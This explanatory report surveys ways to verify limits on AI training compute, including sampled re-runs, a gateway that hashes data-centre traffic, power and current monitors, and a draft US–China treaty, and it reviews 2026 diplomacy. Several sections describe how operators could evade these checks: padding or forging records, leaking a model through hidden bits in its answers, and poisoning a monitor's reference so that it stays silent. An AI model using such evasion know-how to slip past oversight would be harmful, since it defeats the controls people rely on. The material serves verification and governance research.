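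Rerunning an honest computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The verifier must then allow small differences, which a cheater can exploit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that results can be reproduced exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 to make its answers reproducible at scale. A verifier that distrusted the operator's type of chip could emulate it on other hardware, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing.

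An operator can also forge records, for example by presenting pieces of different training runs as one run, or by submitting "training" code that copies a finished model hidden in the data. The verifier can make both harder by requiring random starting values and a random data order that the operator can't choose to suit a forgery. It can also check whether the model fits its most recent training data best, as a model in training should. But random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, and researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

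Under a compute cap, the operator has another reason to exaggerate its declared work. It could claim to have run one job five times, or add pointless calculations to its code and never perform them, then use the spare chip time for something else. Duplicates are fairly easy to find. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations harder to detect, because the declared results would still be correct.

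### How much to re-run

A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. Suppose its declared work is divided into 10,000 records of 10²² FLOP each. The operator could falsify a record by answering customers with a small model while claiming to have used a large one. If each false record frees all the compute it claims, the operator needs 100 false records to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

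The chance of picking at least one false record follows the same formula as the sampling of altered chips, with f as the share of records re-run and m as the number of false ones:

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

| Share of records re-run | 10²³ FLOP hidden (10 false records) | 10²⁴ FLOP hidden (100) | 10²⁵ FLOP hidden (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
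| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Re-running 3 percent of the records would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the 10²⁴ FLOP of the hidden run. The verifier would need about 3,000 H100s running all month.

Smaller records greatly reduce the amount of computation the verifier must re-run. With a million records of 10²⁰ FLOP each, the same hidden run needs 10,000 false ones, and re-running 0.03 percent of the total gives the same 95 percent chance of catching it. About 30 chips could do that. The chance depends mainly on how many records the verifier re-runs, and hardly at all on how many exist. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, whatever the total traffic. Smaller records do require the operator to store more checkpoints or fingerprints.

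These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. If padded code fooled the verifier half the time, the 95 percent chance would fall to 78 percent. Sampling also can't reveal work on chips that the operator reports as idle, because there is no record to re-run.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Re-running works only if the operator can't change its records after learning which ones the verifier wants. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to commit the operator to its records in advance. The device takes a *hash* of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to recover the data.

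The device would handle outgoing traffic as follows:

1. The data centre routes all its outside connections through the device. Guards or cameras make sure that there are no others.
2. The operator and the verifier each commit to a list of random numbers and then reveal it. The device combines the two lists, so neither side can choose the result.
3. The device uses the combined numbers to overwrite parts of each packet that could hide a message, such as freely chosen port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't send a code through the gaps between them.
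4. The device calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the new output produces the same hash.

A verifier could work out a very short message from its hash by hashing every possible message and looking for a match. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically chooses from about 200,000 of them, so a single token would be easy to find this way. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

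The device doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor. Each side relies on some of the components and monitors the others through passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics. The operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, so the hash processor can't use delays to signal. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. This design avoids the expensive factory inspections that rivals would need before they could trust the same guarantee processor.

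Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost.

The complete device is still a schematic design, though its parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar network taps to record trades. The researchers' software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They leave others to work out how to do the re-running and how to search for hidden cables and transmitters.

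The device also monitors only traffic that crosses the edge of the site. Chips that train a model together exchange most of their data inside the building, so the operator could train a forbidden model without sending any of that data through the device. The device is meant to stop the finished model from getting out unnoticed. Taps between the servers would give more direct evidence of training, but the most thorough ones require changes to equipment that chipmakers often build into the same package as the chip.

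A patient operator could still leak the model through its answers to customers. If re-running has to tolerate rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducible answers would close this channel. The operator could also leak information by pretending that chips had failed, but only about one kilobit a day. That is far too little to copy a model but enough to send the result of a secret calculation, such as a password.

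### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable can show that supposedly idle chips were busy. Turning its reading into an operation count is much harder, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found when they measured Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The basic equation is simple:

energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead

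The energy per operation varied from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the format of the numbers and their values. With 16-bit numbers, it still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An operator can therefore run its declared work on data that takes little energy to process, claim that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

The hidden work must also fit into the chip's free time. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, both of these limits apply:

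- Energy: hidden share ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- Free time: hidden share ≤ 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.51 is the energy, in picojoules, of the hidden operation that uses the least energy, and the 0.26 allows for uncertain overhead. The factor of 2 accounts for hidden work with 8-bit numbers, which can run twice as fast. When h is 0.42, both limits are about 1.16. In the worst case, then, the verifier can't use the meter to rule out hidden operations equal to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

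That case gives the cheater every advantage at once, which may be physically impossible. The largest amount that Kimpson and colleagues actually hid in a test was 41 percent. More information lowers the upper limit:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each added to those above | Most hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| The energy use of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
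| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was never in its low-power state before a job | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure reliably from outside. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit near 100 percent. The second row also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the operator's. The third row excludes the hidden operations that use the least energy, such as multiplying zeros. Those operations are useless, but nobody has shown that all useful work uses as much energy as the samples.

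Even if the last figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the operator could hide 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. A power meter therefore seems far too imprecise to enforce a total cap by itself.

### Recognising declared work from its current

Rapid changes in current contain more information than total energy does. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to one of the power supplies of an Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. At different times, the chip processed prompts with a small language model of 168 million parameters, generated answers with it, trained it, did calculations unrelated to AI, or was idle.

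Kimpson's software learned only what the declared activities of reading prompts, writing answers and being idle looked like. It compared each five-second stretch of current with this reference and scored how unusual it was. A separate recording of answers and idling set the threshold, and the monitor raised an alarm when the scores for three out of five consecutive stretches exceeded it.

Kimpson then hid training in five ways, including alternating it with customer work and running both at once. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training. In a continuous test on one day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between customer requests, with a median delay of 3 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the median covers only the other 141. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was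 idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false alarm rate on busy chips is very uncertain.

Unfamiliar work caused problems, and some errors in the reference disabled the monitor without any warning:

| Reference | What happened |
|---|---|
| Complete | Detected all 188 episodes |
| Left out reading prompts | Flagged all honest reading of prompts |
| Contained only writing answers | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
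| Learned only writing answers, but idle time helped set the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms |
| Complete, with 90 seconds of training added to the threshold recording | Missed training that ran alongside customer work without a pause |

If the monitor constantly raises alarms during honest work, the verifier can tell that the reference is wrong. The errors in the last two rows are more dangerous because the monitor stays quiet and appears to work. An operator could cause the error in the last row deliberately by training for a minute and a half while the verifier records. The verifier would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor with training that resembles what an operator might hide. It would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from one session flagged 29 percent of honest answer-writing on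 other days.

Kimpson's monitor, which learns from declared work, still has an advantage over software taught to recognise training, because it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson cites two earlier classifiers with accuracies of 97 and 98 percent, but one of them detected only 43 percent of a disguised form of training it hadn't seen. However, an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip did undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI.

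These results are compatible with the weak limits that power meters place on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy and considered a cheater who could exploit every uncertainty, whereas Kimpson used the detailed pattern of the current. None of the five ways of hiding training in that test adapted to the monitor, and an operator who could test disguises against it might hide training more successfully. Even a perfect monitor would show only that undeclared work had taken place, so someone enforcing a cap would still need to estimate its size.

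False alarms also add up across a large site. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at the same time, as they would in a large undeclared training run, but nobody has tested this.

Metering the whole building at a single point would take far less equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look in a building's power use for the rhythm of a large training run, in which chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. In simulations, their method needed only two meter readings a second and recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

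The best disguise in the study varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. That would make cheating under a cap much less attractive. However, the power data came from a model of a data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

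### From an alarm to a stopped job

Admission control refuses a job before it performs its first operation. All the methods in this section find violations after they start, and some only after they finish. The delay matters because a hidden run keeps using compute until someone stops it. This table assumes that the run uses a tenth of the example data centre, or 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed:

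| Evidence | Delay before the first warning | Work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each chip | 3 seconds | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Power meter for the building, undisguised run | 5 minutes | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Power meter for the building, disguised run | Up to a day | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Weekly re-running of samples | Up to 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Monthly re-running of samples | Up to 30 days | 10²⁵ FLOP |

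A warning doesn't stop the job, because neither the Secure Gateway Device nor a current probe can stop a calculation inside the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer checks, and finally demand a temporary pause or impose penalties. If the first two steps took four days, the run would perform another 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator or its government would still have to agree to the pause.

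The parties could agree in advance that certain alarms require an immediate pause. An operator that refused to pause would be openly breaching the agreement, and its rivals could respond without waiting for proof of what the chips were doing. This could reduce the delay to minutes, but every false alarm would interrupt honest work. Giving the verifier its own power switch would be faster, but it would give the verifier the same control over the operator that a licence issuer has.

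If inspectors discover a forbidden model after training has finished, they could still seal the machines or supervise the model's deletion, provided it hasn't left the data centre. With the Secure Gateway Device in place, the operator might still leak a one-terabyte model through its answers to customers in less than three days, so weekly checks would be too late.

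## A proposed treaty that gathers chips in monitored sites

Inspectors can re-run jobs and measure electric current only in data centres they know about and may enter. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s and would put those clusters under permanent inspection. It is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make one safely, which could take decades. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

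### Free, monitored and banned training

The draft treats training runs differently according to how much compute they use:

| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

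DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds the top limit, as did 50 to 100 models by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because developers have published many of them and nobody can recall the copies. The draft also allows exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A run in the monitored range would go through these steps:

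1. Before it starts, the developer's government reports the run and supplies the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes.
4. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

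If France joined, a French university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need an American and a Chinese inspector on its premises.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Because better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained with the same compute each year, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. These restrictions go well beyond a compute limit and would be harder to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can do some of the work.

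### Moving the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster over the registration size and bring it into a declared site. It would update its register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could write off good chips and hide them.

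Under the proposed treaty, owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and admit inspectors, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites that their owners would access remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft treaty's 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in an appendix. Under that timetable, inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but smaller clusters would take about two years. The two-year estimate seems more realistic, since the appendix describes small clusters as hard to find. A government that followed the appendix's timetable would be in breach of the treaty for well over a year.

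Inspectors at declared sites would combine cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work. These checks don't require new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. If the technical body decided that the available checks couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to turn the hardware off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks.

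### Who can order a shutdown

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would oversee the technical body, whose Director-General could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's approval. All active decisions by the council would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body.

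These rules would work well against most countries if the United States and China agreed, but poorly between those two. If inspectors couldn't rule out a forbidden run at a Chinese site and the technical body ordered a shutdown, China could veto the order. It could also block a short-notice inspection (a "challenge inspection") of an undeclared site on its territory, since that needs consensus too. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention's council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote against it.

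Disputes follow a similar process. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining state can then take the matter to the council, which can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If the council approves an inspection, the accused has another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in those six days.

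If China blocked the council, the United States could still use the draft's last resort, "protective actions". A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site, normally after trying sanctions. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues wrote this into the draft because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. The threat might deter a small state, but a nuclear power would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate if its own data centres were attacked.

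In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre instead proposes requiring any fast-linked cluster that could perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive reports from the hardware and could license a set amount of training or use, after which the chips would need new permission. Aguirre would start with national law, imposing the requirement on hardware makers that operate in the United States or do business with its government.

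The draft treaty's commentary mentions a similar option, in which new chips would run only with continuing approval from several parties. The table compares the two arrangements on the assumption that the United States and China would both have to approve each licence.

| | Draft treaty | Licences from both states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state of a declared site | Runs under inspection | Runs until its licence expires |
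| If one state objects to the other's site | The site's own government can veto a shutdown | The site stops when the licence runs out |
| Main danger | A superpower shields its own violations | Either state can shut down the other's AI industry |
| Hardware needed | Today's chips, with inspectors on site | Chips that enforce licences against their owners |

Scher and colleagues chose what they call minimal deterrence methods, which governments would find easier to accept. The draft treaty is stricter about new training runs in the monitored range, which either country's inspector can reject.

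Aguirre's proposal would also give companies a financial reason to report honestly. The makers and operators of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict "joint-and-several" liability, so a victim could claim the full damages from any of them without proving fault. Companies that reported their compute accurately would be protected from the harshest liability. The draft treaty offers operators no comparable incentive, although it rewards governments that join by letting them keep and buy AI chips.

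### Escape, acquisition and hidden capacity

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory offer a way to test such plans in *How to Catch a GPU*. An agreement that depends on controlling chips has to solve three problems:

- **Escape:** no monitored site breaks the rules.
- **Acquisition:** every new chip that matters goes to a monitored site.
- **Hidden capacity:** nobody has an unknown site large enough to break the rules.

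Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals under these headings. Besides the draft treaty and Aguirre's essay, they covered three works already discussed, by Al Ramiah, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart, along with *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and studies of verification by Wasil and colleagues and Harack and colleagues. Counting the marks in their tables gives this picture:

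| Proposal | Escape (15 types of measure) | Acquisition (11) | Hidden capacity (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The draft treaty is the broadest of the eight proposals and the only one that moves chips into monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals address acquisition and hidden capacity less than escape. The evidence for this is mixed in the case of hidden capacity. Together, the proposals include 47 percent of the possible entries under each of escape and hidden capacity, so the difference comes mainly from how many types of measure exist for each. But two proposals, including Aguirre's, have no way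 to find hidden sites. A governor can't restrict older chips by refusing them licences, because those chips don't request any.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two problems solvable with current technology. If every other check fails at a known site, someone can cut its power at a single point. New chips are traceable because the industry is concentrated. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, one makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. In the worst case, governments could halt production. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, so it doesn't consider whether a government might refuse to let anyone cut the power or use its veto to protect a site.

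### Why detection fails first

Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to try to find the world's largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalogued sites hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence, or 15 percent. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily tell you which building it is in.

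Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence should do better. Even so, one percent of a million chips would be enough for a 10,000-chip site.

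Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, usually by their cooling equipment. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but often has a row of cooling towers, which are unusual on a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of the largest commercial buildings have cooling towers, compared with 3 percent of the others. The coolers for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100s fits entirely in a 12-metre shipping container.

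The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which image-recognition software detected every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones. The study included only four smaller ones, so the true limit could well be lower. Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink, because a 100-kilowatt site is one among millions of ordinary business customers. Both methods work less well when an owner actively hides a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think investigators could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

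How much this matters depends on where the ban starts. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would both ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed.

| Hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
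|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 317 years |

The draft's limit is too low to enforce by satellite, because a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in under two weeks and satellites would probably miss the site. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, because any single site that could reach it in a reasonable time would be large enough to see. But it would let licensed developers train models far beyond the point that Scher and colleagues consider safe.

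Better algorithms weaken both limits. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a dangerous model that requires a 10,000-chip site today would need only a container of 100 chips in about four years. The other two problems grow more slowly, since inspectors already know where the monitored chips are and can follow new ones from the factory. The falling number of chips needed is the best argument for the draft's restrictions on research, because without them the search for hidden sites eventually becomes hopeless.

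Scher and colleagues expect governments to use other methods where satellites fail. Police could compare sales records with declared clusters, question technicians who install cooling systems, and pose as buyers of smuggled chips. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips in. As with the search for distributed training, most of these methods are much weaker when the local government owns the hidden site. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which gives some idea of how many chips could be missing from the records.

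### Objections to the draft

One objection to the treaty is that it would intrude on national sovereignty, since few governments like having foreign inspectors in their most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that states have accepted comparable intrusions, such as international inspections at more than 700 nuclear facilities. Each state could also withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A country that had built its economy on AI would therefore find it very hard to leave.

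This condition is also hard to enforce against a state that leaves without notice. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a state with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and pass 10²⁴ FLOP the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips would be safer, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more. They chose not to require this because existing AI has benefits and because they are optimistic that other states would intervene in time.

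Critics fear that a government with power over all large computers could use it to stay in power permanently, especially where democracy is already weakening. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the system, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build a superintelligence that answered to ten people or fewer. That is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for anyone else the treaty's powers have certain drawbacks and would prevent only a speculative danger.

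Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a different proposal, Plan A, against a similar charge. Under that plan, chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this to ordinary regulation of foods such as eggs or milk. The comparison also fits the draft treaty's chip register fairly well, but the draft also includes interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and bans on some of their work, which are closer to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons than to food regulation.

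Under the draft treaty, people could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or industry. But a halt lasting decades would delay any benefits from better general models, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the delay. Their argument depends heavily on whether governments accept a figure close to that, and expert estimates differ widely.

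Countries that refused to join the treaty would have no legal access to new AI chips or to the machines that make them. Since the United States, China and their partners control nearly all of the supply, this would be a powerful reason to join. Nuclear weapons still spread outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues say their draft has to do better, because even one superintelligence would be too many. They propose using force as a last resort, which carries a risk of war that the draft can reduce but not remove.

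### What rivals had agreed by the end of November 2026

Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their treaty in stages. The first would consist of joint declarations and early work on verification. In the second, the United States and China would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. Limits on training would begin only in the third stage. In 2026, companies and governments took some of the early steps.

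The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" belongs at the beginning of this path because it could only call for restraint, not impose a limit or check compliance. The companies went a little further in September. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI promised to match it. Such evaluators might one day check a compute limit, but the companies didn't set one.

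On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The United States and China had taken a separate first step a few days earlier. After a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for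 the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

Such a channel could still help officials know whom to call if a training run got out of control or one country mistook an accident for an attack. But at the same summit, Trump ruled out a slowdown. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and claimed an American lead of at least a year. Scher and colleagues had put the lead at about six months in 2025. On either figure, the United States is ahead and would give up more than China by stopping. Trump gave the lead as his reason for not opening American AI to China.

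The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese version was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Even on Bessent's account, the understanding covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how much compute anyone may use to train it.

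| Step in 2026 | Limit on compute | Enforcer | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges, September | None | None | Outside evaluators inside two companies |
| White House accord, September | None reported | An overseer promised by Trump, without legal force | Outside auditors |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | None | None | None announced |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | None | None | None announced |

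Compute was a source of conflict between the two governments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States published its rule on remote access to AI chips, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it. Bessent said restrictions on chip sales to China would continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

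Trump also rejected the idea behind the draft treaty in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A shared limit on compute would be such a restraint. Advance notice of large training runs might be easier to agree on because it would restrain nobody, but the two governments would first have to choose a FLOP threshold for what counts as large.
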